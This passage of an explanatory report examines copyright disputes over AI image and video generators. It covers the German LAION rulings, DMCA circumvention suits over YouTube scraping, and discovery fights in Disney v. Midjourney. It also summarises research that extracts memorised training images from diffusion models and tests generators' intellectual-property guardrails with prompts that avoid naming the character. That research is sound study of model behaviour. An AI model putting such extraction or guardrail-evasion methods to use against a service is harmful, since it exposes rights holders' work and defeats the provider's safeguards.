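Hiding a source is generally not an offence either. The closest rule bans people from removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name, if they have reason to know that this will help conceal infringement. Judge Orrick dismissed the artists' claim under this rule in August 2024. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed one against OpenAI to continue, as Barry Sookman reported in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025). A plaintiff can also use concealment as evidence that the defendant knew it was infringing. The source itself can matter too. In *Bartz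 v. Anthropic*, the judge excused the training but not the company's library of pirated books.

### Kneschke v. LAION

German judges have gone furthest in examining the first step, the non-profit's own copying. Robert Kneschke, a professional photographer, sued LAION over one picture, which LAION had downloaded from a stock agency's website to compare with its description. LAION relied on exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of many works to find patterns. EU law requires member states to have two such exceptions, and German copyright law contains both.

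| | General exception (section 44b) | Research exception (section 60d) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone, including companies | Research organisations and other non-commercial researchers |
| Can the owner opt out? | Yes, but for online works only in a machine-readable form | No |
| An important limit | The user must delete copies it no longer needs | An organisation loses it if a company has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results |

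The limit in the bottom right-hand corner is the closest thing in these rules to a ban on data laundering. Kneschke invoked it, citing LAION's links with Stability AI. The Hamburg Regional Court rejected the argument because he had not shown that a company enjoyed preferential access, and LAION had made its dataset available to everyone.

The court dismissed the photographer's claim against LAION on 27 September 2024 under the research exception. According to heise online's *Laion versus stock photographer*, the court found it "doubtful" that LAION could use the general exception, but did not need to decide. The agency's website had prohibited automated downloading in ordinary language, which the judges were inclined to accept as an opt-out.

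On 10 December 2025, the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal. This time the judges held that a reservation in ordinary language was not enough, as heise online reported in *AI Training*. On the research exception, they reasoned that making a dataset and giving it away counts as research even if other people later use it commercially, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025).

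That reasoning protects LAION, but not a company that downloads the same pictures for a product. The company makes its own copies and would normally have to rely on the general exception, a defence that an owner can defeat by opting out properly. The case also did not decide whether training itself is lawful, because it concerned only the copying of a picture to build a dataset, as IPWatchdog noted in *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024).

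On 11 November 2025, in a case about a language model, a Munich court held that the general exception covers copying to prepare training data but does not cover training the model, according to the editors' summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database. The ruling is under appeal.

The Hamburg judges let Kneschke take his case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that in September 2026 that court was preparing to refer the case to the EU's highest court. None of this binds an American judge. Location can also decide a case by itself. In London, Getty dropped its training claim because it lacked evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the UK.

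### Getting past YouTube's locks

Since late 2025, YouTube creators in the United States have been suing over the collection of videos, without claiming copyright infringement. They rely on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that forbids circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work". A company can break this rule before it trains a model.

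The suit against Snap, the owner of Snapchat, shows how the data laundering claim applies to a research dataset. Microsoft Research Asia published HD-VILA-100M in 2021 for non-commercial research only. The dataset lists the locations and time stamps of about 100 million clips from 3,098,462 YouTube videos but contains no video files. Snap later used it to build its own dataset, Panda-70M, with AI-written captions.

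In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), Ted Entertainment, the company behind the h3h3 Productions channel, and two golf channels accuse Snap of using these lists to develop a commercial video generator. They allege that Snap downloaded the videos with yt-dlp, a free program, on virtual machines that kept changing their internet addresses so that YouTube would not block them. They also argue that because the dataset holds only links, whoever uses it, in this case Snap, does all the copying.

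The creators also cite the research-only licence, but it helps them less. The condition is part of Microsoft's terms, so a breach mainly concerns Microsoft. The licence is useful to them as evidence that Snap knew the limits on the data.

Section 1201 appeals to YouTube creators because most have never registered their videos with the Copyright Office, which American owners must do before suing for infringement. Damages start at $200 for each act of circumvention, so one million downloads would mean at least $200 million. Ted Entertainment and the golf channels count each clip as a separate violation, and HD-VILA-100M averages about 32 clips per video.

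Most of the argument is about the difference between access and copying. The Act forbids people to break a lock that controls access to a work, but not one that only prevents copying, although it bans trade in tools for breaking either kind. In February 2026 Nvidia argued that this gap was deliberate and left room for fair use by the public, according to Law360's *Ted Entertainment, Inc. et al v. Nvidia Corporation*. Snap made a related argument in June, that the creators were really complaining about the bulk "copying" of videos they had made public, according to MLex's *Snap files reply in support of dismissing US DMCA case* (2026).

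The creators answer that watching a video and obtaining the file are different kinds of access. In Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in a parallel suit against OpenAI over its video model Sora, they list five measures:

- a "rolling cipher", a changing code that the player must solve before YouTube delivers the video;
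- limits on requests, and blocks on internet addresses that make too many;
- file addresses that work only briefly and for one session;
- CAPTCHA tests, which ask visitors to show that they are human;
- tokens which indicate that a request comes from an approved player.

Ordinary viewers don't notice these checks because YouTube's player handles them. The creators allege that OpenAI bypassed the checks to take and keep the files.

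Judges have mostly let such claims continue. In the first important ruling, in April 2026, the judge in the case against the music generator Udio compared YouTube's cipher with the encryption on DVDs, which earlier courts had treated as an access control because only licensed players can open the disc. He left Udio free to argue later that the cipher works differently, according to Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026). On 19 August a judge in Los Angeles refused to dismiss the suit against Snap and, according to Ted Entertainment, accepted that all five measures could plausibly control access.

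Three more video cases have passed the same stage. In early October a California judge found it plausible that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had circumvented "at least some" of the protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. A week later Apple also failed to get its case dismissed, as MediaPost reported in *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). By early November a New York judge had refused to dismiss a suit against Runway, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. None of these judges has found that a company circumvented the protections. OpenAI's hearing is on 17 December 2026.

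Judge Stein held in the OpenAI case that ignoring a robots.txt file, which website owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away from parts of a site, is not circumvention. He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign.

Another New York ruling concerned a company accused of obtaining data through an intermediary. In July 2026 the judge in Reddit's suit against SerpApi, which scrapes Google's search results, let a claim go forward against Perplexity, an AI search company. Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity set the terms of the scraping and ran the queries itself, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). On that reasoning, a company that hires a scraper may still be liable for bypassing technical protections.

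An appeal court could undo much of this. Yout, a website that turns YouTube videos into files, argues that there is no lock on videos anyone can watch in a browser. The record industry replies that the right to watch a video does not include the right to download it, according to Van der Sar's *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (2025). The appeal was still undecided in April 2026, according to Whitford's *Sustained YouTube scraping claim in US a boost for creators; questions remain* (2026). Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have not brought a circumvention claim against Midjourney or MiniMax.

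### The case for open research data

LAION's dataset contains links to pictures rather than the pictures themselves, as its defenders point out. This is a useful safeguard, since a photographer who takes a picture offline also breaks the link. But Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) explains that LAION had to download Kneschke's photograph to build the dataset, so publishing only links reduces what LAION distributes without reducing the copying.

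Openness is a better defence. Willison could trace WebVid to Shutterstock because its makers had published the whole list, and he and Baio had earlier built a similar search tool for part of LAION's data. Ted Entertainment could count 146 videos from h3h3 Productions in HD-VILA-100M because that list was public too. Creators suing Amazon had no such list, and Amazon called their claims "entirely speculative" because they had not linked the company to certain datasets, according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*. If companies that use public datasets are the easiest to sue, others have a reason to keep their sources secret.

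Leaks can expose a secret training source, but only by luck. In 2024 the news site 404 Media published a spreadsheet from a former Runway employee that listed YouTube channels as training material. Engadget's *AI video startup Runway reportedly trained on 'thousands' of YouTube videos* reports that Runway's newer model produced lookalikes of YouTubers named in the spreadsheet, while an older one produced unrelated people. Hiding a source this way is closer to the ordinary meaning of laundering than anything LAION did.

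Defenders add that research often becomes a product. Universities license inventions to companies, and companies pay for academic work in medicine and engineering without anyone calling it laundering. The comparison is partly fair, but a university that licenses a drug normally owns the patent, while the Oxford researchers did not own Shutterstock's clips. The comparison is least convincing for Stable Diffusion, because Stability AI supplied computing power during the research and was selling access to the model within weeks of its release.

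## How can an outsider show that a generator was trained on a particular work?

Some YouTube creators could look for their videos in a public list of training data, but Disney and Universal had no such list for Midjourney when they sued, so they had to infer what it was trained on from the pictures it produces. An exact copy of a film frame is much better evidence than a recognisable character, which is better evidence than a familiar style.

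US law allows indirect proof of copying. A plaintiff can show that the defendant had access to a work and that the two works share features that coincidence would hardly explain. This establishes only copying. To infringe, an output must also take enough protected expression. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) showed that Stable Diffusion can produce a close likeness of *The Scream*. That likeness is good evidence of training, but it does not infringe because Edvard Munch's painting is out of copyright. A new picture of Darth Vader on a bicycle may well infringe, but it is little evidence of where the model learned the character.

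### A match in a published dataset

The best evidence is the work's entry in a list of training data that the developer admits using. Stable Diffusion is one of the few commercial generators that outsiders can check this way, because its developers named LAION as their source and LAION published its links.

Even then, a match does not quite prove that the generator trained on the work. Developers filter their datasets, so a photograph on the full list may have missed the final selection. According to Somepalli and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained first on more than two billion LAION images and then on about 600 million that software had picked for their looks. The link may also have died before anyone downloaded the picture. Conversely, a search for the owner's web address can miss a picture that is on the list as a copy from someone else's website. A careful search therefore compares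 the images themselves, but this takes so much storage that the Somepalli team searched 12 million pictures instead of two billion.

Someone who has a model's weights but no list of its training data can try a membership test, which checks whether a given picture was in that data. Training lowers a model's error at predicting the noise added to its training pictures, so an unusually low error on one picture suggests that the model was trained on it. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tried this on small models they had trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. To determine what error was unusually low for each picture, they trained 16 comparison models, each on a random half of the set. The test caught 71% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

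None of this helps much against Midjourney. The company keeps its weights private, and Nasr and colleagues estimate that training even one large diffusion model costs millions of dollars, so nobody is likely to train 16 for comparison. A 1% error rate is also a problem in court when the plaintiff wants to test thousands of pictures.

### Near-exact copies

Without a list or the weights, an outsider can still look for outputs that nearly duplicate a known picture. Nasr and colleagues did this systematically with Stable Diffusion 1.4:

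1. They found the images that appeared most often in the training data, counting near-duplicates, and took the captions of the top 350,000.
2. They had the model make 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all, each from different starting noise.
3. They looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 pictures were almost identical. Different noise normally gives different pictures, so a cluster suggests that the model is repeating something.
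4. They compared the suspects with the real training images. The distance between two images was the square root of the average squared difference between their pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and anything up to 0.15 counted as a copy. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

The distance test found 94 copies. By checking the top 1,000 candidates by eye, the team found 13 more that the formula had missed. The paper gives the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107. The difference hardly affects the arithmetic, which gives three very different rates:

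| What the rate describes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 350,000 repeated images that came out as copies | 109 ÷ 350,000 | About 1 in 3,200 |
| Share of all outputs that were copies, at the minimum of ten per image | 1,090 ÷ 175,000,000 | About 1 in 160,000 |
| Share of outputs that were copies when the caption belonged to a memorised image | 10 ÷ 500 | At least 1 in 50 |

Copying can be very rare across the whole service and still almost certain for a particular work if someone enters its caption enough times. A developer would quote the second row, and could add that ordinary prompts should produce copies even less often, since the researchers picked the captions most likely to produce them. The owner of one of the 109 pictures would quote the third. At 1 in 50, someone who enters the right caption 200 times has a 98% chance of getting at least one copy (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰).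 Coincidence is not a serious explanation for ten near-identical copies of a photograph from the same model.

At a rate of 1 copy in 160,000 outputs, a service that generates ten million pictures would produce about 62 copies of the photograph. A judge weighing market harm may care about that number, but it has no bearing on whether the model was trained on the photograph.

A generator's failure to reproduce a work is almost no evidence that the work was missing from its training data. "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" describes a search for copies of 350,000 images, all of them in Stable Diffusion's training data, that found no copy of more than 99.9% of them. So Midjourney could not prove that it hadn't trained on a particular frame by showing that its model doesn't reproduce it.

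The team also tested Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released, and got copies of 23 of its 1,000 most repeated training images. This rate can't be compared directly with Stable Diffusion's 109 in 350,000, because that test included images with fewer repeats. Unusual images allow a better comparison. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 oddest images in its training data, each of which appeared there only once, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 oddest. The researchers attribute the difference to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller dataset. Several of them worked for Google, and an outsider could not have run the Imagen tests because the model's training data was secret.

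Somepalli and colleagues used a looser definition and got a much higher rate. They counted any foreground or background object that reappeared essentially unchanged from a training image. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 9,000 captions picked at random from LAION and used copy-detection software to compare each result with their 12 million training images. About 170 outputs (1.88%) scored above 0.5 for similarity, a level at which the team saw a good deal of copying.

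Many of the copies are partial. Prompts that ended in "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced the same sofa about 20% of the time, with different art above it. None of the 9,000 outputs matched the picture whose caption the researchers had used as the prompt, so a photographer who tried only the captions of their own pictures could miss a copy that appears in response to a different prompt.

The 1.88% figure probably understates copying in this experiment, because the 12 million images searched were less than 0.6% of the training data. It may overstate copying in everyday use, because real captions contain phrases tied to particular training images, and ordinary users might not type those phrases. Both studies tested a model from 2022 that Stability AI has since replaced several times.

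### Why repeated pictures stick

The reason lies in what the model learns to do. During training it sees a noisy picture and a caption, and the best guess it can make at the clean picture is a weighted average of all the training pictures that could be underneath:

best guess = (*n*₁*w*₁*x*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂*x*₂ + …) ÷ (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + …)

Here *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the different training pictures with that caption, and *n* is the number of times each one occurs. The weight *w* = exp(−*D* ÷ (2(1 − *a*))) measures how well a training picture fits the noisy one. *D* is the sum of the squared differences between the noisy picture and √*a* times the training picture, and *a* is again the share of picture in the mix.

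When a new picture begins as pure noise, every *w* is about the same, so the average depends on how many copies of each picture are in the training data. If the caption "a dog on a beach" goes with a thousand different photographs, the average is a blur, and the random noise determines which dog emerges. If a woman's name goes with a hundred copies of one portrait, the average is that portrait from the first step. Every starting point then leads to the same portrait, so Nasr and colleagues could find copies by looking for clusters.

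A model that followed this formula perfectly could only return its training pictures. Real models fall well short of that. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 890 million weights, which is fewer than six per training image even on Nasr and colleagues' low count of 160 million images. It therefore has to rely on patterns shared by many pictures, and it generates new pictures from those patterns. It can come close to the formula's exact answer only where doing so greatly reduces the total error, as with an image that appears many times under a distinctive caption.

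Film publicity fits this description well, since a poster or a famous still usually appears with the film's title next to it.

The experiments mostly support the theory. The images that Nasr and colleagues extracted had usually occurred at least 100 times, although the team searched only among repeated images. Somepalli and colleagues found that the training pictures in their closest matches occurred 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 for a random picture from the same collection.

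Repetition is only part of the cause of copying, however. The Somepalli team trained a model on 300 celebrity portraits, and it copied them freely even without duplicates. A model trained on 3,000 portraits copied less often, and one trained on the full set of 30,000 produced lookalikes but no exact copies. Copying depends on how much training each picture gets relative to the rest, so repeating every picture a thousand times would change nothing if the total amount of training stayed the same.

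Removing duplicates from the training data helps less than a developer might hope. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures and retrained the model. The number of training pictures they could recover fell by less than a quarter, from 1,280 to 986. They expect a bigger effect in large web collections, where repetition is much more uneven.

Memorised pictures can also be detected inside the model. A prompt that triggers one changes the model's estimate of the noise by an abnormal amount, according to research summarised in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026). Researchers can use this to find the words that trigger a copy. Copies of only part of a picture, such as a sofa, are harder to detect. An expert would need the model's weights to run such a test, so in the Midjourney case the test would have to wait for discovery.

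### Getty's watermark

A watermark in a generated image is unusually good evidence because no user asks for one, it has nothing to do with the scene, and it identifies a source. Getty's watermark appears on a huge number of different photographs, so a model can learn it as a normal feature of news and sports pictures. The mark comes out distorted because the model has learned a rough pattern from many examples.

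A distorted Getty watermark in an output is strong evidence that the model trained on Getty previews in general, but it does not identify any one of them. The photograph around it may be new, and the previews may have come from other websites that had copied them. The watermark is therefore a poor basis for a copyright claim over a particular output, which helps to explain why Getty also sued under trade mark law.

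Getty partly won its trademark claim over watermarks in London. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that some pictures from early versions of Stable Diffusion infringed the trademarks of Getty or of iStock, a stock photography site that Getty owns. She described her findings as "historic and extremely limited in scope". Getty had no evidence that anyone in Britain had received a watermarked picture from the later versions. The judge also rejected Getty's claim that the watermarks had damaged the reputation of its trademarks. Getty's remaining copyright claim, about the model itself, failed.

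On 23 April 2026, Judge Trina Thompson ruled on Stability AI's motion to dismiss in Getty's American case. Stability AI had challenged every one of Getty's seven claims except the first, copyright infringement. Thompson let five of the six challenged claims continue (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

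In its trade mark claims, Getty says that people who see its mark on a generated picture may think Getty has some connection with Stability AI. Judge Thompson found this plausible, because Getty had pointed to users who reported distorted marks and had alleged that generated pictures compete with its own. Stability AI replied that Getty was presenting a copyright claim as a trade mark claim, which a 2003 Supreme Court decision, *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox*, forbids. Thompson disagreed, because *Dastar* stops a plaintiff from complaining that someone sold its work without credit, whereas Getty was complaining that Stability AI's pictures carried Getty's name.

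Getty also claims trademark dilution, which is available only for marks that are household names. It cited 2.8 billion searches a year on its website and more than 708,000 customers, which Thompson accepted as enough for now. A claim under California's unfair competition law also survived.

Thompson dismissed the claim about false copyright information. The law on copyright management information forbids supplying false details as well as removing true ones, but a plaintiff must show that the defendant knew the information was false and intended it to cause, help or hide infringement. Getty had adequately alleged that Stability AI knew about the watermarks, but it had not alleged the intent, and it seemed to concede in its complaint that the marks were an accidental by-product of memorisation. She contrasted this with a software case in which the defendant had deliberately put its own copyright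 notice on copied code.

The watermark, Getty's best evidence, is convincing proof of training because nobody meant it to appear. For the same reason, it is poor proof of a plan to hide infringement. Stability AI had pressed the point on intent at the 7 April hearing, according to the Daily Journal's *Stability AI challenges Getty copyright claim over watermark intent standard* (2026). Thompson gave Getty until 7 May to try again.

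Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reported that the judge had also found the copyright claim sufficient, but Stability AI had not challenged that claim, so she had nothing to decide about it. It is also still unclear whether a mark that a model produces by accident counts as a "use in commerce", which trade mark law requires, as two lawyers at the firm Dykema noted in *Northern District of California Allows Trademark Claims Against AI To Proceed* (Fraser and Freire, 2026).

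### Characters nobody named

Most of the pictures in the studios' side-by-side exhibits show a known character in a new scene, so they are weaker evidence of training than a copied photograph would be. The images that Gary Marcus and Reid Southen obtained are stronger evidence because they closely match film frames.

For *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Marcus and Southen tried short prompts on an early release of Midjourney's version 6 over two weeks. Some prompts named a film, others only described a character, and a few did neither. The researchers found hundreds of recognisable characters from films and games, and several pictures that nearly matched specific frames. DALL-E 3, OpenAI's generator at the time, also drew familiar characters from prompts that did not name them.

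Their article shows that such copies exist, but it gives no rate because they did not count the prompts that failed. According to Marcus, other people quickly got similar results, including a journalist at Tom's Hardware, but both models are now old.

By their account, Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, then banned the new accounts he opened to continue. It also added a rule against using the service to try to violate intellectual property rights. Anyone who collects evidence this way needs access to the company's service.

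In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024), He, Huang and colleagues at Princeton and other universities tested five image generators and one video generator on 50 popular characters. An AI model judged whether each picture showed the character, and it was right 82.5% of the time. With the character's name in the prompt, the image generator Playground v2.5 drew about 60% of the characters. With a description of about 60 words that left out the name, it still drew about 48%. The keywords "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce Nintendo's Mario.

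The researchers ranked keywords by how often they appeared beside a character's name in various collections of text. Words from LAION's captions worked best at producing the character, and twenty of them worked better than the full description. This is the most useful result for a plaintiff because it suggests that the models learned each character from captions like LAION's. It doesn't identify the dataset, though, since different collections draw on the same web pages.

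Video generators behave much the same way. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) examines memorization in clips, where a model might repeat a movement as well as a picture. In He and colleagues' tests, the video generator VideoFusion produced about 28 of the 50 characters when the prompt named them, and some of its clips had watermarks. These 2024 tests did not include Hailuo.

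In a study from Sony's AI laboratory, *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested 14 generators in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts covering 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Most models gave a recognisable result for 30% to 45% of the prompts. When the prompt described the subject without naming it, the average was 27% to 28%. Stability AI's paid services refused about 1% of requests and one of Amazon's refused about half, while three models that the researchers ran on their own machines refused none.

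The software that judged whether a picture was recognisable was right only 67.7% of the time in an earlier check, and it tended to identify famous subjects that were not there. Sony owns a film studio and many characters, so it has an interest in the result. The researchers got the prompts without names by asking another AI model to describe a particular subject, so the 27% does not measure how often users get a character by accident. The test did not include Midjourney or Hailuo, and the team states that it did not set out to assess how anyone trained a model.

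Popular subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as obscure ones. This is consistent with repetition driving learning, but the software may just recognise famous faces more easily.

### Why a good Darth Vader does not prove that the film was used

A model can learn a character without training on any footage from the film. The web has many pictures of posters, toys, costumes, lunch boxes and fan art, many with the character's name in the caption. In the formula above, the name is paired with thousands of different pictures, and averaging over them leaves the features they share. For Darth Vader, those are a black helmet, a breathing mask and a cape. The model can then draw these features in any pose, and the result will not be close to any single training image.

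Stable Diffusion can also produce a recognizable picture of a real person without closely matching any training image. When Nasr and colleagues asked it for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was unmistakably him. But the nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away on their distance scale, and an image had to be within 0.15 to count as a copy.

One of Marcus and Southen's most film-like Midjourney pictures turned out to match a publicity photograph by Hot Toys, a company that makes collectible figures.

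A generator trained only on openly licensed photographs can still draw a well-known character. The clearest demonstration, from October 2026, is in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026). CommonCanvas, a generator trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a picture, drew SpongeBob when given the prompt "SpongeBob SquarePants". The paper shows selected pictures without a success rate and does not trace how the model learned the character. One likely route is that people photograph toys, murals and costumes and put the pictures online under a free licence, although they own no rights in the character. Many generators also process prompts with a component that another company trained on its own captioned images, which could teach the model what a named character looks like.

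Midjourney could answer the charge that it copied the films by saying that its model learned Vader from other images on the web, such as posters, fan drawings and photographs of toys. This defense has limits, because Disney is likely to own the posters too, and a fan's drawing can contain the protected character. But the registrations attached to the studios' complaint are for films, episodes and shorts, and a photograph of a toy is only indirect evidence that someone copied *The Empire Strikes Back*.

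An output that matches a particular frame in its composition, lighting and background would be better evidence. But it shows only that the frame was in the training data, possibly as a publicity still, since studios release the most famous frames that way. A match to an obscure frame that never circulated as a picture would point much more firmly to the film itself. So would a generated clip that followed a shot's camera movement from start to finish, unless the shot was also in the trailer.

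### Style

A similar style is the weakest evidence that a generator was trained on a particular work. Somepalli and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for known paintings by around 20 classical and contemporary artists. Sometimes it reproduced a painting's composition fairly accurately, which points to that painting in the training data. In other cases the composition was new and only the style matched. The style could have come from any of the artist's works, or from imitators' works whose captions mention the artist.

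An illustrator can strengthen the case by running the same prompt with and without their name. If the style appears only with the name, a living artist with few imitators can reasonably conclude that some of their pictures were in the training data. They will still not know which ones, and a US copyright claim has to identify the work.

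## What evidence can the two sides in Disney v. Midjourney obtain from each other?

By the autumn of 2026, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. had court orders entitling them to a full copy of the data used to train Midjourney's recent models, so they no longer had to infer what it trained on from the pictures it produces. They were also entitled to samples of what its subscribers had made. Midjourney had obtained much less from the studios, because discovery requests must be relevant and proportionate to the case and cannot cover legally privileged material.

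Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin handles these disputes for Judge Kronstadt, who can overrule him. Richlin's most contested ruling, on 15 June 2026, dealt with two requests from Midjourney. The company wanted the studios' records about their own image and video AI, and every prompt that the studios or their lawyers had typed into Midjourney while preparing their complaints.

### The studios' own use of AI

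In its August 2025 answer to the lawsuit, Midjourney stated that "many dozens" of its subscribers used the studios' corporate email addresses, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Midjourney files answer to Disney suit* (2025). In a joint report filed with Disney and Universal that October, Midjourney added that visual-effects firms working for the studios also use its service. It also said it believed the studios had built or used other models trained on public pictures and text.

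Midjourney accounts under studio email addresses are weak evidence of company policy. Disney alone employs more than 200,000 people, and some will have signed up out of curiosity. Midjourney wanted any records of studios training their own models on other people's work, which would be much more embarrassing.

| What Midjourney requested | Outcome in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Plans, research and approvals for the studios' AI | Only for AI intended for consumers, which the studios had largely agreed to |
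| Approvals to make AI pictures or video of the characters in the suit | Only for output intended for consumers |
| Training datasets, data sources and model weights | Only for AI meant to make consumer pictures or video of the works in the suit |
| Records of AI that the studios use internally | Refused |
| Prompts behind the pictures in the complaints | The studios had agreed to hand them over |
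| Prompts the lawyers tried but did not use | Refused |

The law firm Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown* corrects some headlines that suggested the studios had to reveal their internal AI use in general.

Midjourney's main argument concerned the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use. It argued that if the studios were building diffusion models with the same methods and the same kind of data, they were conceding that such models produce something new. Richlin disagreed because the question is what the defendant did with the plaintiff's work. He followed judges in New York, one of whom had refused in 2024 to let Microsoft and OpenAI investigate how the New York Times used AI, holding that fair use requires scrutiny of the defendant's use, as SDNY Blog reported.

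Richlin also cited the Supreme Court's remark in its 2023 *Warhol* decision that copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet objects on her blog that a studio training an image model would be a different user with the same purpose as Midjourney. She has a point about *Warhol*, but the New York rulings support Richlin's conclusion without that decision.

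He treated consumer products differently because of the fourth fair-use factor, harm to the market. If Disney sells AI-made pictures of its characters, or plans to, Midjourney may be taking customers from that business. Documents about the business could show how large the harm is, or that there is none. An internal tool that a director uses to sketch scenes has no customers for Midjourney to take.

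### Unclean hands

Midjourney also wanted the records to support a defence called unclean hands, which lets a court refuse to help a plaintiff who has acted wrongfully in the matter in dispute. Richlin noted that courts rarely accept this defence in copyright cases. The wrongdoing must be serious and directly related to the infringement claim, and it must have injured the defendant personally.

The last condition is the hardest for Midjourney to meet. If Universal had trained a model on photographs without permission, it would have injured the photographers, not Midjourney. Tushnet remarks drily that Midjourney's injury would have to come from the studios using this lawsuit to prevent competition.

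Shumaker doubts that Midjourney is really making an unclean hands argument, and thinks the company is mostly trying to undermine the studios' claims about harm and safeguards. But Midjourney names unclean hands as a defence in the joint report. It also argues there that the studios accepted its conduct by using its service, and that they have licensed some of their works to it. The licensing argument may rest on Midjourney's terms of service, which give it a licence over whatever subscribers submit. At most, that licence would cover material submitted by someone with authority to license it.

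### Midjourney asks for a second opinion

On 29 June 2026 Midjourney asked Judge Kronstadt to overturn parts of the ruling. It argued that there was no basis for distinguishing consumer AI from internal AI, according to Mealey's *Midjourney Urges 2nd Look At Movie Industry AI Use Discovery Ruling* (2026). Videomaker's *Midjourney says studios train their own AI on copyrighted work* quotes the argument of Midjourney's lawyer, Bobby Ghajar. He said that a studio training a model on unlicensed pictures to make storyboards, the sketches directors use to plan scenes, would show an industry custom just as well as a consumer product would.

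Midjourney also renewed its request for all the studios' prompts, according to a Ukrainian news site (Сизов, 2026, *Midjourney*). The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, has called the requests a "fishing expedition" (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*).

Richlin's distinction makes sense for market harm but less sense for custom, because copying pictures to train a storyboard tool is the same act as copying them to train a public one. Midjourney may have a better argument about licensing. If the studios trained on pictures without paying for them, they would have a harder time arguing that companies normally pay for such material.

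When Kronstadt heard the request on 17 August, he questioned the limits on discovery and suggested that the studios' own use of copyrighted works could be relevant to licensing markets, according to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026). A judge's questions at a hearing are a poor guide to the result, and a district judge normally overturns a magistrate judge's discovery ruling only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. As of 6 December 2026, Chat GPT Is Eating the World had listed no decision.

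### The prompts the lawyers did not use

The studios' lawyers generated more pictures than they used in the complaints. Richlin held that the unused ones were protected "work product", meaning material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. The rule lets lawyers investigate a case without revealing their thinking to the other side. He reasoned that unused prompts get the strongest protection because they reveal which examples the lawyers considered and rejected.

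Midjourney replied that the studios had given up this protection by typing the prompts into its service, whose terms make prompts and pictures public by default. Richlin rejected that argument too. Lawyers lose the protection when they act inconsistently with the contest between the parties, and investigating a defendant's product before suing is an ordinary part of that contest.

He added that nothing stops Midjourney from looking for the prompts in its own records. The ruling could therefore hurt Midjourney less than it first appears. The company can probably use the prompts printed in the complaints to find the accounts they came from, then see what other prompts were entered from those accounts. It would miss any attempts the lawyers made from other accounts.

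Tushnet criticizes the ruling for making it harder to find out how much effort it takes to get an infringing picture. If thirty-one prompts all worked the first time, that would suggest the generator has no effective protection, but if the lawyers needed thousands of attempts, Midjourney could argue that its service rarely copies anyone. A magistrate judge in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a case brought by music publishers, found such numbers relevant, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney's motion to compel discovery* (2026).

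Whether a picture infringes does not depend on how many attempts it took to produce. The number of attempts matters more for fair use and for judging guardrails. Tushnet suggests a compromise in which the defendant first offers evidence that it tried to prevent copying, and the plaintiff must then show that the protections failed. The plaintiff could do this without revealing its lawyers' work.

### Tens of millions of subscriber prompts

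Midjourney had also warned that the studios could inflate the damages by presenting their own engineered pictures as typical. Richlin answered that the lawyers' unused prompts were "infinitesimal" compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works. The two sides were already working out how to examine the subscriber prompts by statistical sampling.

An example with invented figures shows how a small sample can describe so many prompts. Suppose that subscribers typed 20 million prompts connected with the studios' characters, and that each produced one picture. An expert draws 1,000 of them at random and finds that 300 of the pictures, or 30%, infringe. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error is:

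1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 1,000) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

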